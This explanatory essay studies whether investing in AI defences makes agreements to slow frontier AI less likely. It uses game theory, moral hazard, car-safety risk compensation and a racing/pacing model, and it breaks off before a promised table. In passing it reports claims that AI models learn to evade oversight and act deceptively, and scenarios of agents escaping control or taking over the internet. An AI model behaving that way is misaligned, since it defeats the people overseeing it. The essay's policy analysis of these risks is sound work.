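# Does investing in AI defences make agreements to slow AI less likely?

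## Defence and restraint as two answers to AI risk

People can use advanced AI systems to break into computer networks or to work on biological weapons, and the systems can also act outside the control of the people who run them. Companies and governments can respond to these risks in two broad ways. They can limit how fast or how far anyone develops the technology, or they can let development continue and protect against its dangers, for example by monitoring AI systems at work, securing the computers that such systems might attack, and preparing for accidents. Many of those who worry about AI want some of both. But a company or government that feels well protected may see less reason to join an agreement to slow down, or to keep to one it has already joined.

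The choice between defence and restraint became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investment in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. The heads of several rival companies backed him, but the American and Chinese governments did not. George Kurtz, chief executive of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, objected that dangerous models already circulate, including some open-weight models that anyone can download and run. "The genie's out of the bottle," he said in an interview that Asianet Newsable (2026) reported. According to *Pour le PDG de CrowdStrike, il est déjà trop tard pour ralentir*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, he wants companies instead to monitor AI agents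 (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) in real time, stop them when they overstep, and field AI defences at least as strong as the agents. CrowdStrike's shares rose nearly 14% on the Monday after Amodei's essay, while several large AI stocks fell, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

The two positions are closer than this makes them sound. Kurtz still wants laboratories to secure their models during development. In the November 2026 sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and he counts AI systems among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. But Kurtz doubts a slowdown would achieve much now, and he fears heavy regulation would hold back American companies while their competitors carried on. If companies and governments build the defences Kurtz asks for, does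 the slowdown Amodei asks for become harder to agree on?

### What counts as restraint and what counts as defence

Restraint is a limit that an AI actor accepts, alone or jointly with others in an agreement, on how fast or how far it develops AI capabilities. An AI actor is a company or state whose choices affect the pace of frontier AI development, where "frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. Restraint comes in degrees. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, the international agreements that Amodei discusses include a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. He regards a general pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development, as the hardest to achieve.

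Defence is any measure that lowers the harm from AI without limiting its development. It comes in three kinds.

- Monitoring means watching AI systems, or the companies that build them, for signs of danger. Kurtz's real-time watch on agents belongs here. So do the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, outside inspectors with an office and a company laptop who check whether a developer follows its own safety practices and who report incidents.
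- Hardening means making something more difficult to misuse, steal or break into. Developers can harden the AI system itself, for instance by training it to refuse help with a cyberattack. They can harden the data centres that hold the model files against thieves and saboteurs. Banks, hospitals and power companies can harden their own networks. Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, describes a typical weak point in Asianet Newsable's *CrowdStrike President Warns AI Models Are Learning To Evade Oversight, Act Deceptively*: an agent works with the permissions of the person who instructs it, and if those are too broad, or stay active after the task ends, the agent can reach data that nobody meant it to have.
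- Wider resilience covers what the rest of society does to leave fewer openings for an attack and to recover from one. It includes patching (repairing known flaws in software), biosecurity measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, and incident response, the work of containing an attack and restoring what it damaged.

Restraint and defence can be hard to tell apart. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs and will slow progress. A test that takes three months delays a model even if nobody has set a limit. On the definitions above, the test is a defence, and a rule that forbids further training until the model passes it is restraint. Export controls fit neither definition, because they limit a rival's development without its agreement. According to The Indian Express'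 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced AI chips from China while democratic countries slow down.

One measure can also serve both defence and restraint. Amodei values embedded evaluators, a form of monitoring, largely because they could verify whether a company keeps a promise to slow down. Whether investing in defences makes agreements to slow AI less likely may therefore depend on the defence.

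### Why restraint needs an agreement

A leading AI company could in theory slow down without anyone else's agreement, but it would lose revenue and perhaps its lead, while everyone, including its competitors, would share the gain in safety. In a hypothetical example with five leading companies, slowing down costs a company $3 billion and reduces expected losses (the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability) by $1 billion for each of the five. A company that slows alone spends $3 billion for a $1 billion benefit, so it refuses. If all five slow, each spends $3 billion and receives a $5 billion benefit. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has likewise said that AI companies have little incentive to slow individually.

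Many defences work without others' cooperation. A bank that secures its own network keeps most of the benefit whatever the AI companies do. An actor can therefore buy such protection before negotiations over restraint start, or even when they are going badly.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only their own. The outcome need not be good. When all five companies develop at full speed, which the literature calls racing, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because any one of them would lose $2 billion by slowing alone.

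The example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each actor does better by racing, whatever the others do, but when they all race, they all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Gene Munster, an investment analyst, cited the dilemma in September 2026 when he predicted that the companies would barely slow down.

In a coordination game, by contrast, the best choice depends on what the others do, and there is more than one equilibrium. If a single racing company were enough to cause the disaster in the example, slowing down would help only if all five companies did it, and would then save each of them $5 billion. A company that expected the other four to slow down would do the same, since it would pay $3 billion to save $5 billion, but it would race if it expected even one of them to race.

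Munster's diagnosis is common, but others are plausible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing AI firms that start level, at the highest capability that current safety knowledge can handle. Each can race, or it can pace, which means developing no faster than safety knowledge advances. Over a middle range of risk, perpetual racing and safe pacing are both equilibria, because the danger is high enough to keep two pacing firms from racing but too low to make pacing worthwhile against a rival that always races. Which game the actors are playing therefore depends partly on how dangerous racing is to them, and defences can change that.

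An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, even without an authority to compel them. In the coordination version of the example, a pact among all five companies holds by itself, because a company that left would bring back the disaster the pact prevents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each member gains $2 billion by leaving as long as the others stay, so the pact needs something more, such as a credible threat that the others will go back to racing. A government can also bind the companies on its own soil by law. No court can do the same to the United States or China, so self-enforcement matters most for agreements between states.

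### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that defence "undermines" restraint may mean any of the following.

- Defence reduces the need for restraint: with good defences in place, a given slowdown prevents less harm than it otherwise would.
- Defence reduces the willingness to agree on restraint: well-protected actors accept weaker limits, or none.
- Defence leaves the world less safe overall: the restraint that actors give up would have prevented more harm than the defences do.

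In his remark about the genie, Kurtz argues that restraint at the frontier achieves little because capable models are already in circulation. That would be a reason to doubt the value of a slowdown even if no defences existed.

The need for an agreement to slow AI and the willingness to make one don't always change together. If AI companies protect only themselves, they may want an agreement less while the public needs one as much as before. Actors who overrate their defences also become less willing to agree, without good reason. Defences might instead make a slowdown less urgent without affecting negotiations, if the parties were never going to agree anyway.

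The world can become safer even if defences make the parties less willing to slow down. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a disaster over some period is 30% if everyone races and 10% under an agreed slowdown. Defences then make the parties feel safer, and the agreement collapses. If the defences cut the risk of racing to a quarter of its original level, the chance of disaster is 7.5%, which is lower than under the agreement. If they only halve it, the chance is 15%, which is higher. The break-even point is a cut to one third. This assumes that the agreement would otherwise have held. If it was never going to come about, the baseline is 30%, and any defence that reduces the risk is a gain.

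The same reasoning fits into one line. Let H be expected harm, D the amount of defence and R the amount of restraint that actors choose once they know D. The effect of a little more defence is then

dH/dD = ∂H/∂D + (∂H/∂R) × (dR/dD)

The term ∂H/∂D is the direct effect of defence on harm with restraint held fixed, and it is negative if the defence works. The product that follows it is the indirect effect, through restraint. More restraint lowers harm, so ∂H/∂R is negative. If defence makes actors less willing to hold back, dR/dD is also negative and the product is positive, which means the indirect effect raises harm. Defence then makes the world less safe only if the indirect effect is larger than the direct one. If a defence makes restraint easier to agree on, as evaluators might by verifying that promises are kept, dR/dD is positive and both effects lower harm.

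The sign and size of dR/dD are therefore the most useful things to know, but there is hardly any record of agreements to slow AI from which to estimate them.

### The parallel with climate bargaining

Economists have studied a similar question in climate policy for much longer. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide that one country does not emit reduces warming for every country so, as with restraint, one party makes the sacrifice and all share the benefit. Adaptation means reducing the damage that a given amount of warming does. A sea wall protects only the coast behind it, and much adaptation is private in this sense, like the bank's secure network. Economists have used formal models, data on countries' behaviour and laboratory experiments with real money to study whether countries that can adapt emit more and become less willing to join climate agreements.

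Arms control is the other main comparison, and Amodei likens a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. It resembles AI more closely in some respects, since it also involved a few powerful rivals, but there are only a handful of arms control agreements to learn from.

The climate results need adjusting for AI, however, because nearly two hundred countries negotiate over emissions, whereas only a few companies and two states matter most at the AI frontier. The commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies now dominate the frontier. With fewer actors, each keeps a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint and has fewer others to watch, which should make agreement easier than it is over climate. Open-weight models weaken this advantage if they let many more groups get close to the frontier.

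The advantage of coming first has the opposite effect. A country that keeps emitting while others cut saves money but does not gain power over them, whereas many people in government expect AI to confer such power. Donald Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", as TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports, and Amodei himself regards a Chinese lead as a grave danger. Climate-agreement models that leave out this motive probably understate the temptation to break an agreement on AI.

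The losses from AI may also come more suddenly than those from climate change. Much of the damage from warming builds up over decades, so a country can raise its sea wall as the water rises and repair what it failed to protect. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a network of hijacked computers, and some in the field fear that AI could kill everyone. If a defence fails to prevent a sudden and total loss, there may be nobody left to improve it. It is hard to say how this affects the prospects of agreement. A disaster that would also strike the winner of the race gives all the actors a reason to hold back, but only if they believe it could happen, and Trump has called such fears a hoax.

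Security companies want more capable AI to defend against AI, whereas a country can build a better sea wall without more warming. Sentonas argues that defenders must have the same technology as attackers. A limit on AI capabilities could therefore hold back some of the defences too, which gives actors who rely on AI for protection another reason to refuse such a limit.

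## How protection can weaken the case for restraint: substitution and moral hazard

If defences reduce what a company expects to lose in an AI disaster, the company has less to gain from restraint. It may therefore hold back less, even if it judges the danger correctly and pays for its own defences. This effect is called substitution. Moral hazard also weakens restraint, but it arises because somebody else pays for the defences or bears part of the loss.

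### Smaller losses and less likely losses

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a risk besides buying insurance. Self-insurance reduces the size of a loss, and self-protection reduces its probability. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records self-insures against a cyberattack, because it can restore the records afterwards. If it also repairs flaws in its software, it self-protects, because fewer attacks succeed.

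Peter (2024), in *The economics of self-protection*, writes out their standard model. A person with wealth w spends an amount e on self-protection and then faces a probability p(e) of losing ℓ. She chooses e to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − ℓ) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

where u measures how much she values a given amount of money. Spending more lowers p, but she pays e whether or not the loss happens. What she gains from a slightly lower p is the reduction multiplied by the gap between u(w − e), her position without the loss, and u(w − e − ℓ), her position with it. Anything that makes ℓ smaller narrows that gap, so the same reduction in p is worth less to her.

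Restraint by an AI company or a state works like self-protection, since slower development is supposed to make a disaster less likely. Suppose that holding back lowers the probability of a disaster by ten percentage points, and the disaster would cost the actor $60 billion. If the actor cares only about expected losses, restraint is worth $6 billion to it. A defence that halves the damage cuts this to $3 billion. A defence that prevents half of all such disasters at any pace of development has the same effect, because holding back then lowers the probability by only five points. If restraint costs the actor $4 billion in lost sales, either defence is enough to make it race instead of holding back.

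Defence can substitute for restraint only if both address the same danger. Suppose an actor faces a 20% chance of ruin from AI, which restraint would halve, and a separate 30% chance of ruin from a natural pandemic. Restraint then lowers its total risk by seven percentage points rather than ten, because 30% of the time the pandemic would have ruined it anyway. A defence that removed the pandemic risk would raise the value of restraint to the full ten points. Better biosecurity could therefore make an actor more willing to slow AI to the extent that it stops natural outbreaks, and less willing to the extent that it stops people who use AI to make pathogens.

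### A game between two actors

An actor's gain from restraint also depends on what its rival does. In a hypothetical game, two AI actors, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. Before any losses, each gets 10 if both hold back and 11 if both race. If only one races, it gets 14 and the other gets 6. Racing can cause a catastrophe in which each actor loses L. The probability of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 0.1 if one does and 0.2 if both do. The tables show each actor's payoff after subtracting the expected loss, with A's first.

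With L = 60:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | −1, −1 |

Holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does, so the actors don't need an agreement. Holding back gives an actor 10 rather than 8 if the rival holds back, and 0 rather than −1 if the rival races.

With L = 45:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 1.5, 9.5 |
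| A races | 9.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

Now there are two equilibria, as in the middle range of risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each actor does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (a payoff of 10 rather than 9.5), and by racing if it expects the other to race (2 rather than 1.5). An agreement can help just by giving each side reason to expect the other to hold back.

With L = 30:

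| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A races | 11, 3 | 5, 5 |

The game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both actors race and get 5 each, instead of the 10 that mutual restraint would have given.

Against a racing rival, holding back is better if 6 − 0.1L is more than 11 − 0.2L, which requires a loss L above 50. Against a rival that holds back, it is better if 10 is more than 14 − 0.1L, which requires L above 40. A defence changes behaviour only if it moves L across one of these thresholds. If it cuts L from 100 to 60, both actors still hold back, and if it cuts L from 30 to 20, both still race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, treats AI development as structurally a prisoner's dilemma. In this example it is one only when L is between 5 and 40, so the actors' defences help determine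 which game they play.

Cutting L from 60 to 30 leaves both actors worse off even if the defence is free, because each gets 5 instead of 10. The loss would have to fall to 5, a twelfth of its original size, for mutual racing to give each actor as much as mutual restraint did. But if the loss starts at 30, any further reduction makes both actors better off. At L = 15, for example, each gets 8.

The actors may buy defences even if they foresee this result. Suppose each can buy protection for itself alone. If A cuts its own loss to 30 while B's stays at 60, A races and B still does best to hold back, so A gets 11 and B gets 0. If B then buys the same protection, both race and get 5 each. Protection raises an actor's payoff from 10 to 11 if the other has none, and from 0 to 5 if the other has it. Each therefore buys it, although both would have been better off if neither had. Buying defences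 is then itself a prisoner's dilemma, and two actors who wanted to preserve their restraint would have to agree on defences as well.

### Fear of disaster and fear of losing the race

A defence can also change how much an actor loses by coming second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, treat the two fears separately. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that may be able to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses puts safety first and can still win in the end, but its chances are worse if its rival races. Their model has four main variables:

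- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, falls on both states, whichever of them built the system. It is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, describes how unpredictable the race is. When it is low, even a small lead makes victory almost certain.

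The authors assume that a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it has built. They chose this figure in light of surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are highly uncertain. In one survey, with more than 2,700 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%.

The variables produce four strategic "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would be so harmful that racing is not worth it. In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each fears pausing while the other races, as in the game with L = 45. In Preemption, both race because they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe. The game with L = 30 would fall here. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake a cautious leader. This world has no counterpart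 in the symmetrical tables.

Every boundary between these worlds comes from the same condition, that a state pauses if C + 1 is at least W multiplied by a number that depends on the other variables and on what the rival does. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas imply that both race if C is below about 1.6, both pause whatever the other does if C is above about 8.9, and they are in Trust in between. A defence that makes loss of control look less harmful therefore favours racing. If it lowers C from 10 to 5, a pause that needed no agreement comes to depend on trust, and if it lowers C to 1, both states race.

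Defences may lead the laggard to abandon restraint before the frontrunner does. If the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and W and σ are unchanged, it pauses regardless of its rival once C passes about 1, whereas the laggard joins the pause only if C is at least about 3.7. A defence that lowered C from 5 to 3 would leave the frontrunner's incentives to pause intact but cause the laggard to race.

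A smaller winner's advantage has the opposite effect. With W = 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for two equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so the states pause at a lower level of perceived harm from catastrophe. A state might reduce W by hardening its networks so well that a rival with better AI could not use that AI to coerce it. Greater uncertainty about the race also favours a pause, because neither side can count on winning.

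Many defences would lower both C and W. A secure power grid, for example, is harder for either a runaway AI system or a hostile state to damage. Since pausing depends on the ratio of C + 1 to W, such a defence makes a pause harder only if it reduces C + 1 by a larger proportion than W. If C falls from 3 to 2, C + 1 falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and a fall in W from 1 to 0.75 would exactly cancel the effect. To predict how a defence affects an agreement, one would need to know whether governments see it mainly as protection from AI or from each other.

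Roussel and colleagues point out that states act on the harm they perceive from AI. The researchers think this perceived harm has risen since 2023, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. But if states act on perceptions, a defence that merely looks effective weakens the case for a pause as much as one that works.

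The model is of limited use here because it contains no defences. States cannot invest more in safety while they continue to develop, though the authors leave that option for later work. A single number fixes both the 15% risk and the speed that a racing state gains, so the model cannot easily represent a defence that makes racing safer without slowing the racer. Each state also chooses only once, between two options. Older race models let each side choose its level of caution on a continuous scale, but the authors think a choice between two policies is closer to how governments decide.

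### When someone else bears the loss

AI companies don't bear all the losses they might cause. If a company's agent breaks into banks and hospitals, those institutions and their customers suffer much of the damage, and taxpayers may fund the defences that limit it. The company therefore has reason to take more risk than it would if it had to pay for the damage and the defences itself, a problem called moral hazard.

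The term "moral hazard" comes from insurance. A driver with full theft cover has less reason to lock the car. In *Moral hazard*, Arnott and Stiglitz (1986) analyse the case in which the insurer can observe the accident but not the precautions against it, and so cannot tie the payout to them. If the insurer can observe precautions, insurance need not discourage them. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising Ehrlich and Becker, explains that a fairly priced premium falls when the customer takes more precautions, which rewards prevention. Ehrlich and Becker thought that without this reward, insurance would usually discourage self-protection, because it narrows the gap between the customer's income with and without the loss.

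The same reasoning applies to public protection against AI. If a government covers the damage from any AI incident, whatever the developer did beforehand, developers have less to lose by racing. Helping only those that keep to a safe pace gives developers a reason to hold back, but the government then has to know how fast each developer is moving, just as the insurer has to know whether the driver locks the car.

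Moral hazard also changes who gains from a race. In the game with L = 60, suppose a government promises to reimburse each actor for half its loss. Each actor now stands to lose 30, so both race and get 5, just as they did when a defence halved the damage. But the damage is still 60 each, and the government expects to pay 6 per actor (a 0.2 chance of paying 30), whereas it would have paid nothing under restraint. A defence that displaces restraint at least reduces the harm, while a bailout only shifts part of the loss to someone else.

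In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a related argument about companies that put AI agents to work. Running agents is becoming very cheap, but checking their work takes human time, which stays scarce. A company that skips the checks keeps the profit, while the risk spreads across the economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that having AI systems do the checking creates false confidence, since the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks. This warning bears on George Kurtz's proposal to field AI defences at least as strong as the agents they watch, because strength doesn't help if both systems overlook the same thing.

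Catalini and colleagues want governments to treat the means of checking AI as a public good, and to adopt liability rules under which companies bear the risks they create. They do not conclude that society should spend less on defence. Subsidised checking alone could encourage companies to deploy more recklessly, but liability would give them a reason not to. Their argument is theoretical and concerns how companies use AI agents, so it applies to the pace of frontier development only by extension. It suggests that the people who worry most about moral hazard in AI need not oppose safety work and can instead ask who pays when it fails.

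A state can face a similar problem even if it pays for everything itself. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year. Six-foot dikes reduce this to one year in six, and fifteen-foot dikes to one year in eleven. The island can also prepare for floods by stockpiling food, and prevention makes this easier. To have 100 pounds ready for each flood, it must put aside 100 pounds every dry year with no dikes, 20 pounds with six-foot dikes and 10 with fifteen-foot dikes.

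The island might instead have one ministry build the dikes and another run the stockpile. If the stockpile makes up the whole loss at a fair price, a flood year is no worse than a dry one, so the dike ministry sees no benefit in preventing floods. It overlooks the food that the island would no longer have to put aside if floods were prevented. Ihori and McGuire show that the ministry then builds no dikes, and they call this a self-inflicted moral hazard. The cause is poor coordination, not one party shifting losses onto another. They also argue that most governments manage prevention and preparation separately. A government could make the same mistake with AI if its incident-response agency took the rate of disasters as given and its negotiators assumed that the agency would cope with them. It could avoid the mistake by counting the savings in incident response among the benefits of a slowdown.

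### The evidence from car safety

People who pay for their own protection and suffer their own losses may still become less careful when they feel safer. This is called risk compensation, and economists have argued about its size for half a century, mostly in relation to cars. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) quotes an earlier argument, from around 1939, that better brakes would not make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and keeps the same relative margin as before.

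In the mid to late 1960s, the American government made several car safety features compulsory, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, windscreens that resist penetration, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. The economist Sam Peltzman examined trends in road deaths and concluded that the rules had not reduced them. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he reasoned that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. According to Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Peltzman thought that extra deaths outside the car had offset the lives saved inside it. Robertson objected that several other researchers had found large reductions in occupants' deaths from seat belts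 and safer designs.

Some later studies found a much weaker response. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in data over time, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths substantially, with little or no sign of compensation.

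Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note in *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* that most tests had found that drivers compensate to some extent for safety measures by taking more risks, but that these tests relied on aggregate data. Their own study found that riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

Estimates of how much seat belts reduce deaths depend heavily on the method used. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) compares them. Crash tests and studies of police accident reports put the reduction at 40% to 60%, while studies that compare death rates across states as seat-belt laws come into force put it at about 10%. Crash tests cannot measure whether people drive faster when they wear a belt, and police reports leave out everyone who avoided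 a crash, but a state's death rate reflects both.

If compensation explained the whole difference, drivers would be giving up between three quarters and five sixths of the protection. That is an upper limit, because people who choose to wear seat belts also tend to drive more carefully, which makes belts look more effective in accident reports than they are. Maheshri and Winston also acknowledge that the studies don't all measure the same quantity. Even on the lower estimate, seat belts save lives. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review, in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, that he had never advised anyone against wearing one, and that his critics accepted the basic theory and disputed only the size of the effect.

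Competition may make the response larger. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the average number of driver casualties unchanged because drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. A racing driver who uses a safer car to go faster may win the race, while an ordinary motorist saves only a few minutes. AI companies in a race have a similar reason to respond to better protection by moving faster. The drivers' estimated response was also larger when the analysis was limited to changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. Protection of that kind resembles self-insurance, so preparing for AI incidents might weaken caution more than preventing them does. However, the evidence is thin because it covers only one decade of one sport.

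Driving is an imperfect guide to agreements to slow AI, because drivers don't negotiate with one another over how fast to go. Experiments on climate cooperation are a closer comparison, because their participants must decide together whether to prevent a shared loss.

### Whether a net gain survives when everyone shares the loss

Seat belts still reduce deaths if drivers offset only part of the protection by driving less carefully. The same might be true of AI defences. For example, a defence that halves the damage from a disaster reduces expected harm as long as developers' response to it less than doubles the probability of the disaster.

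If an actor bears the whole loss and judges it correctly, a defence leaves that actor better off by its own standards, even if it responds by taking more risk. The actor could have kept its old habits and enjoyed the extra safety, so it must value what it gains from taking more risk above the safety it gives up.

That argument fails when the risk falls partly on people whom the defence doesn't protect. Suppose the expected harm from crashes is 100 for drivers and 100 for pedestrians. Seat belts halve the harm to drivers in a crash, but drivers then drive less carefully, which makes crashes 20% more likely. The drivers' expected harm falls to 60 and the pedestrians' rises to 120, so the total drops from 200 to 180. If the pedestrians' harm had started at 300, the total would have risen from 400 to 420, even though the drivers gave up only a small part of their protection. An AI company that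 secures only its own systems is like the drivers, and the rest of the world is like the pedestrians. An AI catastrophe could harm far more people outside the company than inside it, so even a small increase in risk-taking could outweigh the company's gain in safety.

A defence that protects everyone equally, such as a software patch that every network installs, avoids this problem. But it may still do harm if it undermines an agreement, because a pact to hold back can collapse altogether, whereas drivers adjust their speed gradually. In the two-actor game, halving the loss in a catastrophe from 60 to 30 raises the probability of catastrophe from zero to 0.2 and each actor's expected loss from zero to 6. Neither actor could have prevented this by staying careful, because the other would have raced anyway.

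Restraint is less likely to collapse if actors can loosen it by degrees. With a better defence in place, two companies might shorten a testing period from three months to two and keep the rest of their agreement. People who think fear of disaster currently holds the actors back have more reason to worry about a collapse than those who expect a race whatever happens.

Misplaced confidence increases the danger. Suppose A and B believe a defence has cut the loss from 60 to 30 when it has done nothing. Both race, expecting a payoff of 5 each, but their true expected payoff is −1, compared with 10 if they had never bought the defence. Crashes are frequent enough for insurers and statisticians to discover that a safety device doesn't work. AI developers can learn from small incidents in the same way, but they can't test a defence against the worst disaster by letting one happen. Smaller errors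 also weaken restraint. If the true loss is 60, restraint depends on trust once both actors wrongly believe a defence removes more than a sixth of the damage, and it fails without enforcement once they believe it removes more than a third.

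## Two AI developers choosing between racing and pacing

In the two-actor game, each side decides once whether to race or hold back. In practice, AI developers can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, includes both the changes in speed and the progress in safety research. Their model suggests that investing in defence favours racing if it makes getting ahead of safety research less dangerous, but favours pacing if it speeds up that research.

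### How the model works

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety knowledge and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, a racing firm advances twice as fast as safety does. A pacing firm develops at speed g, the same speed as the threshold.

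A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet, and it may grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because a model that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

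Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits, per unit of time, of

e^(αA − βB)

where α is greater than β and both are positive. The firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. With α = 2 and β = 1, an advance of 0.1 raises a firm's own profits by about 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, each earns about 11% more. Development itself costs nothing, so a firm slows down only because of the danger or because of how its rival will respond.

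The two economists look for pairs of plans, one for each firm, that neither firm would ever want to depart from. Each plan tells a firm what to do for every combination of the two firms' capabilities and the threshold. They focus on two of these equilibria. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms with equal capabilities race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it. If one firm is behind, it catches up at full speed while the leader decides when to wait for it.

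### Three ranges of risk

Which equilibria exist depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise along the way. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the two are equal. The paper's Theorem 1 divides the possibilities into three ranges:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium of this kind keeps two level firms on the threshold for good.
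- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The lower cutoff compares a joint race with joint pacing. When both firms pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) without risk. When both race, profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a hazard of λ reduces the value of future profits as much as cutting their growth rate by λ would. Joint racing is therefore worth more than joint pacing if λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β). A single firm can also secure at least the value of a joint race by racing alone from the threshold, because the danger depends only on the leading capability and a slower rival takes less of the firm's business. Below the lower cutoff, each firm would therefore abandon pacing even if it were sure that the other would keep pacing.

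The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is on the threshold with a small lead and expects its rival to race whatever happens. If the firm briefly slows to speed g, it avoids the hazard while it does so, but it gives up capability at rate 1 − g, which lowers its profit growth by (1 − g)α. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, which is the upper cutoff. The cutoff does not depend on β because the rival races either way. Above it, a plan to race in every position fails because a firm with such a lead would slow down instead.

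When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, a firm may want both firms to pace but refuse to slow down first. In one of the paper's illustrations, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the effective hazard is 0.9. A leader that paces until its racing rival catches up, and then races too, gets a total value of 0.3396 for each unit of current profit. If it races at once, it gets 0.3448, which is only about 1.5% more but enough to rule out slowing down first.

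Fierce competition doesn't necessarily make this worse. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the range in which both equilibria exist is wider when firms take more business from each other. Because much of these firms' progress cancels out, a joint race is less attractive to them, but the reward for racing against a rival that never slows stays the same.

An agreement can help most in this middle range, as in the game with L = 45. The firms can back it by threatening that both will race forever once either stops pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, permanent pacing is sustainable if and only if it is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before. Below that cutoff, no self-enforcing agreement can keep the firms on the threshold for good, so they would need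 an outside authority to do so. The result assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, and a delay makes pacing harder to sustain.

### Less danger or faster safety

The paper does not model investment in defence. The extension below and its arithmetic are not from the paper.

Some defences lower the hazard above the threshold. For example, if power companies disconnect their control systems from the internet, an AI system that escapes its developer's control is less likely to cause a disaster that ends the whole AI industry. Other defences make the threshold rise faster. The two economists describe the threshold as the state of institutional preparedness or of AI alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), so a sustained increase in that research would raise g.

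Suppose the hazard is 0.8 at every distance above the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. The table shows what happens if a defence halves the hazard, if safety progress speeds up to 0.7, or if both happen.

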